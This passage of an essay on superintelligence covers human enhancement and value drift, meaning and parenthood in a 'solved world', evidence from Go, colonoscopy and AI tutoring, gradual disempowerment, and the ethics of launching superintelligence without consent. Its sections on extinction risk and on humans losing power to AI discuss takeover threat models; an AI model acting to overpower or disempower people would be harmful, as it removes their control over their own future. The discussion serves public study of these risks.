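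His view also weakens the contrast with AI, because he held that the cause of these connections doesn't matter. An AI trained on everything humans wrote has absorbed many of their ideas, so it is connected to past people to some extent. But after ten steps, even the faster-changing Maria would keep 90% of her links, and no AI trained on general human writing is connected nearly that closely to any particular person. The two routes differ most in their early stages, which people are deciding about now.

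### Drifting away from our own values

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks why Yudkowsky's worry about AI values shouldn't also apply to other humans. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If a superintelligence shared all of them except our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standards their ideal future is almost worthless.

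Moral theories mostly agree about everyday cases, such as not stealing from the poor, because people build the theories to fit those cases. They disagree more about extreme cases. Someone who wants the most happiness can run a soup kitchen with someone who wants the least suffering, but if each had total power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its strange values, and Carlsmith points out that this is equally true of people. Carlsmith describes the claim that all humans would agree after enough reflection as a convenient hypothesis, so far undefended. In the discussion thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one reader takes Carlsmith to mean that if Alice became dictator of the universe, Bob might be about as unhappy as if she had filled the galaxies with paperclips.

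Carlsmith extends this distrust to an absurd conclusion, that a person can't trust even their own future self after reading a book or falling in love. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

The argument is strongest when one mind pushes a single goal to its limit everywhere. In Hänni's future, many people keep influencing one another and nobody remakes the universe alone. That should limit how far people drift apart, but they could still all drift in the same direction. Learning alone can change what a goal means. A commenter on *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* suggests that an AI might learn that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds too. Enhanced people who had promised to protect humanity could reach the same conclusion.

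Preventing all drift would also be bad. In another essay, Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's fear that one generation might gain the power to fix the values of all later ones. Lewis compared good teachers to old birds teaching young birds to fly, and the new controllers to poultry-keepers who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. If Europeans in 1700 had permanently fixed everyone's values, many of us might still approve of slavery. It seems better to let values change, as long as people can examine the reasons for a change and reject them. Gradual human growth leaves much more room for this than a superintelligence whose values its makers fix in a few years, perhaps by accident.

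### One enhanced person with too much power

Starting out human offers little protection if one person becomes far more intelligent than everyone else. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes the hope that an enhanced person would carry out a "pivotal act", such as stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI, so that humanity could take its time. Anyone able to do that could also do great harm, and the post acknowledges that typical people handle new power badly. It proposes choosing candidates with long careers of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and enhancing a group instead of an individual.

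In a comment on the post, Hänni suggested looking for people who had kept promises even when doing so hurt them and they expected no reward. Kindness alone might not be enough, because a kind person who became vastly more intelligent could decide that the atoms in existing people would do more good if used for something else. The post's author replied that killing people isn't kind, but agreed that promise-keeping mattered and said they had no principled way to select for it.

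Carlsmith describes how easily people excuse their own power. A modest person might leave the presidency to someone wiser, like Lincoln. If anyone can become as wise as Lincoln, that reason to defer weakens, and people are left trusting their own good intentions. Societies that have suffered under dictators have learned to distrust such confidence and rely on rights and checks and balances instead. A more intelligent Stalin would still be a tyrant, and he might need fewer helpers and never grow old. Agar similarly warns that radical enhancement could lead posthumans to tyrannize humans.

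### Hänni's precautions

Hänni doubts that any formula could make self-improvement safe, but suggests some precautions. A mind should change or add small parts one at a time, because making a new mind from scratch is an extremely frightening way to improve. It should leave an earlier version of itself to examine the new one and undo the change if necessary, and the new version should be honest with its reviewer. Several reviewers of different ages could also vote.

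These would help with ordinary mistakes. Suppose each of a thousand changes has a 0.1% chance of going seriously wrong. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If reviewers catch nine mistakes in ten, that chance falls below 10%. But if the reviewers share a blind spot with the mind they are checking, the same kind of mistake will get past them every time.

Choosing a good reviewer is also hard. The version from last year understands the new one but has drifted almost as far, while the version from a thousand years ago still has the original values but may not understand the new one. Parfit described a similar problem in the story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, giving the land to the peasants, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he changes his mind. The promise is useless if she always sides with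 the older man, but if she always sides with the younger one, he can't correct a youthful error.

Hänni wants the arrangement to stay open to revision, since any fixed procedure would eventually become a formality that no longer works. That is sensible for a mind acting in good faith, but a tyrant could dismiss the reviewers. Restraining one enhanced person requires other people of similar ability whose power does not depend on that person's consent. Hänni's idea of humanity growing together could provide such people, as long as nobody gets far ahead.

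Changes are much easier to undo in a computer copy of a brain than in a living person. Nobody can store last year's version of a living brain, and parents can't take back a grown child's genes. Even for copies, Hänni notes that undoing a change might just mean terminating the changed version, which could amount to killing someone. The nearest equivalent for biological humans is to enhance one generation modestly, see how its members turn out, and let everybody else keep their votes. At 25 years a generation, a thousand such steps would take 25,000 years.

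Hänni says the same precautions might become a guidebook for a human-level AI that properly cared about humanity, but calls that plan crazy. Careful steps can at best preserve the values a mind starts with, and we know far more about the values humans start with than about an AI's.

Hänni also considers couples who stay in love while both change, but admits that the comparison is imperfect because couples grow together. A greatly enhanced person would have to keep caring about people who could no longer be their intellectual partners. Many people do this for a parent with dementia, which is encouraging, but most of us treat other animals much worse.

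## Human growth and parenthood if superintelligence works as hoped

A greatly enhanced human might lose interest in people who think more slowly. Suppose instead that somebody builds a superintelligence that always stays interested in us, is safe, shares its wealth with everybody and will do almost anything people ask. Would people still learn, achieve things and raise children in worthwhile ways, or would so much help make those efforts pointless?

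Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this question. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that in most earlier utopias, people still have problems but handle them better. For example, the government shares scarce goods fairly, and sick people get good free care. Bostrom instead imagines a "solved world", in which machines do virtually everything better than people can, and technology can reshape bodies and minds at will.

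### When nobody needs your effort

Bostrom describes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, there are no jobs left for humans. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this, since some groups in the past have lived well without working for money. In deep redundancy, effort outside work becomes pointless too.

According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom finds that many activities we think of as valuable in themselves lose their appeal once they stop being useful. For example, a woman might go to the gym to stay fit and because she enjoys the exercise. If tiny robots in her blood kept her just as fit, she would lose her first reason for going. The same technology could also give her the enjoyment while she lay on the sofa. Nor would she need to study French if a machine could edit her brain to teach her the language overnight.

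This reasoning doesn't apply when part of the goal is to do the thing yourself, as it was in Maria's friendships. If your grandmother wants you to learn the old family songs, a machine can't satisfy her by learning them better.

Bostrom thinks people in a solved world could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty, understand the world and do things for their own sake. They could set goals for themselves or one another, as they do in games. They could also fill roles in a shared culture that only they can fill, such as keeping up a tradition or honouring their dead. Machines could supply much of the pleasure and beauty without anybody improving at anything. Games and traditions leave more room for growth, since people get better at both through practice.

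*Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Robin Hanson's blog, quotes a reviewer who complained that the book surveys possible answers but ends without choosing one. That complaint is fair from anyone who wanted a prediction. A more basic problem is that Bostrom's answers suit some people much better than others. A chess player would lose little in a solved world, while a nurse who loves her work because patients need her would lose most of what she loves about it.

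Chace doubts that we would ever reach such a world, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. New problems may well keep appearing, and Hänni similarly expects thinking never to end. But new problems would not keep humans useful, because a superintelligence would be better at solving those too.

### Parents and the perfect nanny

Bostrom applies the same argument to raising children. In a passage that The Independent quotes, he says a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, so that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". The substitute might make the right mistakes on purpose, since a child who never experienced any would be unprepared for other people.

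The Independent mentions a child's drawing for her parents as an exception to what machines do better. A superintelligence could draw a much better picture, but her parents want the one their daughter drew. Similarly, she may want her father to tell her a bedtime story even if he tells it badly. But bad parenting, unlike a bad drawing, harms a child who didn't choose it.

How much harm it does therefore matters a great deal, and Bostrom's word is "slightly". Many children today would do slightly better with calmer, richer or better-educated parents, yet hardly anyone thinks their parents should give them up. We accept a small loss because the bond is valuable to both the child and the parents, but we don't accept a large one. For example, it would be terrible for a mother to insist on treating her son's leukaemia herself when doctors could cure him.

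If superintelligence works as hoped, parents could reasonably leave their child's medical care to the AI and still read the bedtime stories themselves. The AI could also coach them, further reducing the harm from their mistakes. Keeping the child's affection would be harder. A three-year-old might well prefer an AI nanny that is never tired or cross, and parents might have to limit the child's time with it.

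Parents also grow by raising children, partly because so much depends on what parents do. If an AI caught every serious mistake, less would depend on it. But grandparents, who can usually hand the baby back, often find looking after a grandchild deeply rewarding. Parenthood with such an AI would probably still be worth wanting, though it would be less demanding.

### Living beside a superior mind

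In his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky raises a different worry, that people might hate being overshadowed. The essay is part of Fun Theory, his series on what would make a future worth living in.

His main example is the Culture, a civilization in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its human citizens are healthy and beautiful and live for about 400 years. Enormous artificial intelligences called Minds run everything and give citizens almost anything they want, never telling them to work out how to get it themselves. The citizens play very complicated games, but little of lasting importance depends on who wins, and they don't seem to grow wiser with age. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was the urge not to feel useless.

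Yudkowsky compares the Culture's humans to the four children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who are supposed to defeat the White Witch, although the great lion Aslan really does it. He then asks readers to imagine having the Culture's health, wealth and freedom with or without the Minds. He suspects that many would rather have no superior beings around, at least for now, and would want humans to remain the main characters in their own story.

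He doesn't oppose building a superintelligence, but he suggests making the first one without consciousness, if possible, so that it would be a powerful process and not a rival person. Humans could then grow more intelligent at a pace that suited them, and decide later which new minds to create. If people with ordinary human emotions must live alongside superintelligences, he wants the superintelligences to stay out of the activities that give those people purpose. In another essay in the series, *Free to Optimize*, he suggests that people may be better off in a world with improved rules, which they can understand and use to shape their own lives, than in one with a god who answers prayers.

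It is hard to say where such a superintelligence should stop helping. Yudkowsky thinks people in need of rescue should get it as fast as possible. That clearly covers a child with malaria, but it is much less clear whether it covers a student who is failing physics or a man whose marriage is falling apart. If the superintelligence helps with everything, it becomes Aslan again. If it holds back, somebody will suffer so that other people's efforts can matter, and that person may reasonably object.

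One commenter on the essay pointed out that among six billion people, at least one will want to become as powerful as a Mind immediately, and will then overshadow everyone else. Preventing this means restricting one person's growth because others aren't ready for it, which the commenter called an odd moral stance. It seems less odd if that person would also gain power over the others. Another commenter thought the Culture needed its Minds to stop people from seizing power, but the Minds could do that without otherwise taking part in human affairs.

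### Go players, doctors and students

The board game Go has had something like this arrangement since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players study with superhuman programs but compete without them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a rating above 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. By the standard formula for such ratings, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

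*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) compares more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. Professionals began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves became more closely linked with good play.

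The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, and other evidence supports this. *Computers and chess masters* describes research finding that the quality of play was fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available, and then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, although their peers did.

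So people can still grow alongside a far superior AI, even in the skill at which it surpasses them. Go has also remained popular. But the players in the study earn their living by beating other humans in tournaments that exclude machines, which gives them strong reasons to improve. Nobody would exclude a superintelligence from cancer research for the sake of human researchers. The study also measures players' moves, not how they feel about making them. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

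Doctors have fared less well with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in earlier trials it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about eight percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had used AI performed without it.

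The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after it, that rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. If AI caused the drop, the doctors missed adenomas they would have caught before in about one patient in 17.

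That is a large drop for three months, but the evidence that AI caused it is fairly weak. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some other change at the centres may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Scientific American reports that the researchers think constant exposure to such tools can leave doctors less motivated and focused.

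If a superintelligence examined everyone, patients would be no worse off if doctors lost this skill. The study is still relevant to human growth because it suggests that people can get worse at something simply by having good help. This also matters for safety if humans are supposed to check the machine's work.

Schools offer a more direct test, since their purpose is to help people grow. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average student up to about the 60th percentile, and more than those students typically learn in a year. Stronger students gained most. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low found that an AI tutor within the online lesson site Khan Academy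 added little to the small gains students made without it, mainly because students seldom used it. Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

Most of these results may be explained by whether people used AI to learn or had it do the task for them. Go players learned from the programs and then had to play alone, and the pupils in Sierra Leone had a teacher directing their work. The doctors had a machine doing part of the task for them, and the university students may have used theirs in the same way. The studies differ in too many other respects to prove this explanation. If it is right, a generous superintelligence could help people grow a great deal by teaching them, as long as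 they sometimes chose to be taught instead of just getting the answer. But the players, doctors and students all had a match, a patient or an exam to prepare for, and in a solved world many people would have no such reason to learn.

### What mathematicians want from mathematics

Mathematicians are already arguing about whether answers are useful without the work of finding them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

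The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they see a solution as only a means to understanding. In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem almost always needed new ideas, and others then spent years discussing and simplifying them until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also give students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that a flood of bare answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared getting answers this way to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

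Another medallist, Timothy Gowers, gives a good example of what a climber learns on the way. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which had defeated mathematicians for over 300 years. He started by writing down cubes and subtracting each from the next:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- And again: 6, 6

The last row is always 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that fourth powers end the same way at 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. He never proved the theorem, but when teachers later covered this subject, he understood it much better because he had discovered it himself.

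Even so, Gowers could not fully agree with the declaration, as he explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems. Gowers is in the second group, and he doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a clear example of that group. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

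A superintelligence could give mathematicians who mainly want to understand the best teacher in history, because a machine that can find a proof can probably learn to explain it too. But mathematicians who want to be first would almost never be first again. Shared rules that leave some problems for humans could help them, as rules do in Go, but only if everyone agreed, because a company that wanted publicity could use a superintelligence to solve any of those problems in a week.

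In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, says mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that nobody mourns the lost skill of finding a ship's longitude now that satellites do it. The comparison works for people who need a theorem to build something, since sailors wanted longitude only to reach port. It works less well for Gowers at 11, who would have gained very little from being handed the proof.

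The other reply, by the mathematician M. Levent Doğan, is harder for the medallists to answer. Universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. If superintelligence made everyone rich, mathematicians would no longer need to publish to earn a living, and those who love understanding could pursue it for its own sake, though fewer people might do so without jobs and prizes. If technology could put understanding straight into people's heads, as Bostrom imagines, they could have even that without working for it.

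### Institutions that no longer need people

So far we have assumed that people will keep the wealth and freedom to live as they like. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that they could lose both without any AI rebelling. Their argument, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference that year, has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly.
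2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will lose influence in both ways.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Each system affects the others. For example, companies that get rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
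6. People could therefore permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, and in the end perhaps the means to survive.

Businesses and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, and superintelligence could end that dependence. In the United States, workers earn about 60% of national income and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so businesses mostly have to make things that people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues say that this need helped persuade states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. A government that got its money from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to do either, which would be bad for human growth in particular. Employers and families might also stop investing in skills before AI can replace those skills.

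Some people reply that humans would always have work, because trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything. Commenters on *Amputation of Destiny* discussed this using an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets from one unit of resources, and a human can make one of either. If keeping the human uses no resources, it is worth letting them make widgets. But if the human also uses up a unit of resources, that unit is better given to the Mind. Humans need food and land, so being slightly useful may not be enough to earn them a living.

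A better reply is that people who own things don't need to be useful. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares in companies, government redistribution or a basic income could keep people well off even if wages fell towards zero. To use invented numbers, if the economy grew a thousandfold while humans' share of income fell from nearly all of it to 1%, humans would still be about ten times richer. But if land became a thousand times more expensive because AI companies wanted it for data centres, renters could afford only a hundredth as much land. People who already owned their homes would be much safer, which is a reason to spread ownership widely before AI takes over most work.

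Law could also protect people, as it already protects many whom the economy doesn't need. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again and care for people with severe disabilities. But most of these people have relatives who work, and pensioners vote in large numbers. Countries that live on oil money show what can happen when a government doesn't depend on its people's work. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, while Equatorial Guinea's rulers have kept much of theirs and left most people poor. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that it matters whether democracy or the wealth comes first.

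Aligned AI might solve the problem, but only if it is aligned with everybody, not only its owner. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI do what its owner intends isn't enough. A thousand companies with perfectly obedient AIs would still compete to replace their workers, and any company that refused might go out of business. A superintelligence that cared about everybody could stop this by guaranteeing each person an income, some land and a vote that counted. This report's question assumes that kind of superintelligence, which is a lot more than most engineers mean by alignment.

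If superintelligence works as hoped, people would be like children with very good parents, comfortable but dependent on someone else's kindness. Children are usually happy with this because they will grow up. Human enhancement might let adults outgrow their dependence too, but without it the dependence could be permanent. Some people would mind this very much, while others would hardly think about it.

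### More time and more children

The people with the most to lose from a safe superintelligence are those who do difficult work that others need, such as researchers and surgeons. They also write most of the essays on the subject, but far more people have never had much chance to grow. A girl who leaves school at 12 to look after her brothers won't lose the chance to prove a great theorem, because she never had it. With a patient tutor and enough money, she could learn more in ten years than she otherwise would in her whole life. She might never discover anything new, but nearly everything people learn now is already known to someone else.

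Longer lives would allow much more growth. A person with centuries of health could become a good doctor, then a good violinist, and still have time to learn Chinese. It is uncertain whether most people would use the time this way. Americans spend about half their leisure time watching television, according to time-use surveys, and an AI could make much more tempting entertainment. But people often watch television because they are tired from work, so this is weak evidence about what they would do with decades of free time.

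More free time and money should also help people who want children. In a 2025 United Nations Population Fund survey of 14 countries, 39% of people said that money had limited or would limit the size of their family. Yet birth rates have usually fallen as countries have become richer, so wealth alone may not raise them. Lotteries give better evidence of the effect of wealth because the winners are random. In a study of Swedish lottery players, David Cesarini and colleagues found that men who won later had more children, but women who won did not.

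AI could also reduce births. Kulveit and colleagues note that many people lack affection, patience and understanding from others, and that AI companions can supply these without limit. Someone with a perfect artificial partner may never look for a human one. A generous superintelligence could encourage its users to meet other people, but some users would not want that encouragement.

Long lives would also create a shortage of room. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued and people lived for 1,400 years on average, as Bostrom's models assume, the population would eventually level off at about 180 billion. To keep it at today's 8.2 billion, people could have only about six million babies a year, or one for every 22 born now. Parents could spend much longer with their children and know their descendants many generations on. But a world where almost nobody died would have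 very few children, unless people moved into space or found a way to live comfortably on a far more crowded Earth.

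## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

A man with a failing heart may choose a dangerous operation because the life at stake is his own, but he may not choose it for his neighbours. Anyone who launches a superintelligence makes a similar choice for 8.2 billion people. Imposing that gamble on people who have not agreed to it could be wrong even if it would give the average person many more years of life.

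### Risks people impose on each other

People routinely impose small risks on each other. Everyone who drives to work has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian who never agreed to that risk. We allow this because the risk to each pedestrian is small and most pedestrians also benefit from cars and ambulances. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public. Launching a superintelligent AI with a 10% risk of killing everyone would impose a thousand years' worth of that risk at once. The launch might still be justified, because it could offer people much more than a factory offers its neighbours, such as a cure for ageing, but the comparison suggests that the justification would have to be very good.

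Medicine has a closer precedent. In the 1990s, surgeons hoped to transplant pig organs into people who were dying for lack of human ones. Patients could accept the danger to themselves, but a pig virus might have adapted to humans and started an epidemic. In 1998 the transplant researcher Fritz Bach and colleagues called for a moratorium until the public had debated it. Many people died waiting for kidneys in the years that followed. In 2024, surgeons in Boston gave a living patient a pig kidney after scientists had disabled the most worrying viruses in the pig's DNA.

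In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström insists on informed consent for superintelligence too. But nobody could get consent from everyone. If one person in a million refused, about 8,200 people would refuse, and babies can't consent at all. Doctors sometimes operate on an unconscious patient because they presume he would agree, but most adults can tell us whether they agree. We therefore need another way to decide when a risk is fair to people who have not accepted it.

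### What each person could reasonably reject

The contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Under this test, we compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is trapped and getting painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt the match however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses much.

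To apply this to superintelligence, suppose that launching it today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that twenty years of safety research would cut that chance to 2.4%. Suppose also that a successful launch gives everyone still alive a very long life.

| Person | Chance of a very long life if the launch is today | If the launch is in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with one year to live | 80% | Almost none |
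| Healthy child of five | 80% | About 97% |

If we judge objections by the chances people face beforehand, the woman's objection is stronger than the child's. Waiting lowers her chances by 80 percentage points, while launching today lowers the child's by only 17. It doesn't matter that healthy children greatly outnumber people with a year to live, because contractualists don't add objections up. So contractualism, which seems designed to protect people from other people's gambles, can support a hasty launch.

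Some contractualists instead judge objections by how things turn out. If a launch today fails, the child dies at five and loses the long life she would probably have had if the launch had been delayed. That is as much as the woman could lose, and the child has lived far fewer years. The child would also be killed by other people's choice, whereas the woman would die of an illness. Most people think this difference matters a great deal. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to get a heart for another, even if the second will otherwise die. By this reasoning, the child could reasonably reject an early launch, and I find no comparable reason the woman could give for demanding one.

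Neither of them has much reason to accept a permanent ban if a safe launch would bring centuries of health. Under a ban, the child could expect perhaps 75 more years.

Contractualism is harder to apply to people not yet born. If a launch kills everybody, they will never exist, so they can't object. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has argued that contractualists can therefore condemn extinction only for what it does to people who exist. But if a launch leads to a permanent tyranny, anyone born into it could reasonably object to the launch. Someone born after a ban could also reasonably object to the ban if she dies of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured.

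### Nobody asked the sick

People who want to build superintelligent AI quickly often appeal to the interests of the sick. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a possible cure. Many dying parents would surely refuse, and nobody has asked the families either.

A ban also imposes deaths without consent. If a superintelligence would have saved the woman with a year to live, she will die because of a ban that nobody asked her about. She might compare herself to a patient whose government forbids her to take an experimental drug. Since 2018, American law has let some dying patients try drugs that regulators have not yet approved. But those drugs endanger only the people who take them, and no government would let a patient take one that had a one in five chance of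 killing everyone in the country.

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer, that superintelligence would kill these patients anyway, holds only if disaster is nearly certain. If the risk is 10%, a long ban would probably lead to deaths among people now alive that superintelligence could have prevented, and the ban's supporters should admit this. They can still argue that nobody is entitled to be rescued at the risk of everyone else's life.

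### When the most optimistic group decides

Several companies may soon be able to launch a superintelligence without asking anyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is dangerous even if every company means well. Suppose each of five companies will launch if it thinks the risk is below 10%, and their estimates are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 5%. The average estimate is 29% and four of the companies would wait, but the fifth launches.

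The problem gets worse as more groups become able to act. If a launch would be a mistake, and each group independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that somebody launches is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n groups:

| Groups able to launch | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Real companies read much of the same research, so their mistakes overlap and the danger grows more slowly than it would if their mistakes were independent. But they also want money and fame, which can tempt them to be optimistic.

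Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage groups from acting alone. If ten groups launched only when most of them agreed, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 65% to about one in 6,800 on the same assumptions. But it is hard to get a company to hold back when it expects a rival to launch anyway.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group would then decide for everybody. If a safe launch needed the agreement of all ten groups, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would block it about 65% of the time.

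### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is the best-known attempt to take the decision away from the companies. It proposes a prohibition that could be lifted only with broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Scientific agreement addresses the size of the risk, and public support is a rough substitute for everyone's consent.

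The Future of Life Institute's count of signatures includes 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

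In *Aligned to whom?*, from their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can support a ban without agreeing on whose values a superintelligence should have, or even on whether anyone should ever build one. The Statement's list of signatories supports this. Agreeing to end the ban would be harder, because the Statement sets no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't define strong public support. Strong public support could mean a majority of Americans or a majority in every country, and even the stricter requirement would let a majority accept the risk for everyone else.

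### What polls can tell us

With the Statement, the institute published a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm first told 2,000 American adults what superhuman AI would be able to do, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. It then found that 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it, and 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to.

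Three polls from September 2026 asked about AI in general. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the first, by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press. The second is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); El Balad reports the rest of that poll's figures on the pace of AI development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that the third was conducted for Politico.

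| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey released with the Statement | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is controllable and safe; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | What American AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety; 47% slow down; 14% keep the present pace; 5% speed up |
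| Politico | Whether to pause AI development | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |

The wording of a poll clearly affects the answers. Far more people chose a pause in the Politico poll than chose a stop in the Quinnipiac poll, which also offered the option of slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, and that most think the US must develop it faster than China. Slowing down while staying ahead of China may be impossible without an agreement between the two countries.

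Campaigners can also stretch the results. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, so the other 95% include about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business. The 64% in the table include the 30% of respondents who would never allow it, so only about a third of respondents wanted proof of safety first.

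Bostrom's models imply that old people have the most reason to hurry, but they don't seem eager to in these polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 60% of people aged 60 and over said AI was developing too fast, compared with 70% of those under 30 (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In the survey released with the Statement, opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older and supporters younger. Old people may care more about their grandchildren than about living longer, or they may not believe that AI would extend their lives.

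None of these pollsters offered people Bostrom's bargain, a stated chance of death in return for a stated chance of centuries of life. They also polled only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. Aguirre said that his institute, unlike the companies, had asked humanity whether the companies' plans were acceptable, but it had asked only 2,000 Americans. Polls also can't establish how dangerous a launch would be or whether a majority may risk a minority's lives. Still, the results make it hard to claim that the public has silently agreed to a race.

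### Which mistake people could undo

People can usually end a delay in building superintelligent AI, but they may be unable to undo its launch. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some genetic engineering experiments, and within a year they had agreed on safety rules for resuming them. But when the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise, the ban lasted more than fifty years. People who die during even a short delay will never receive any benefits the technology brings.

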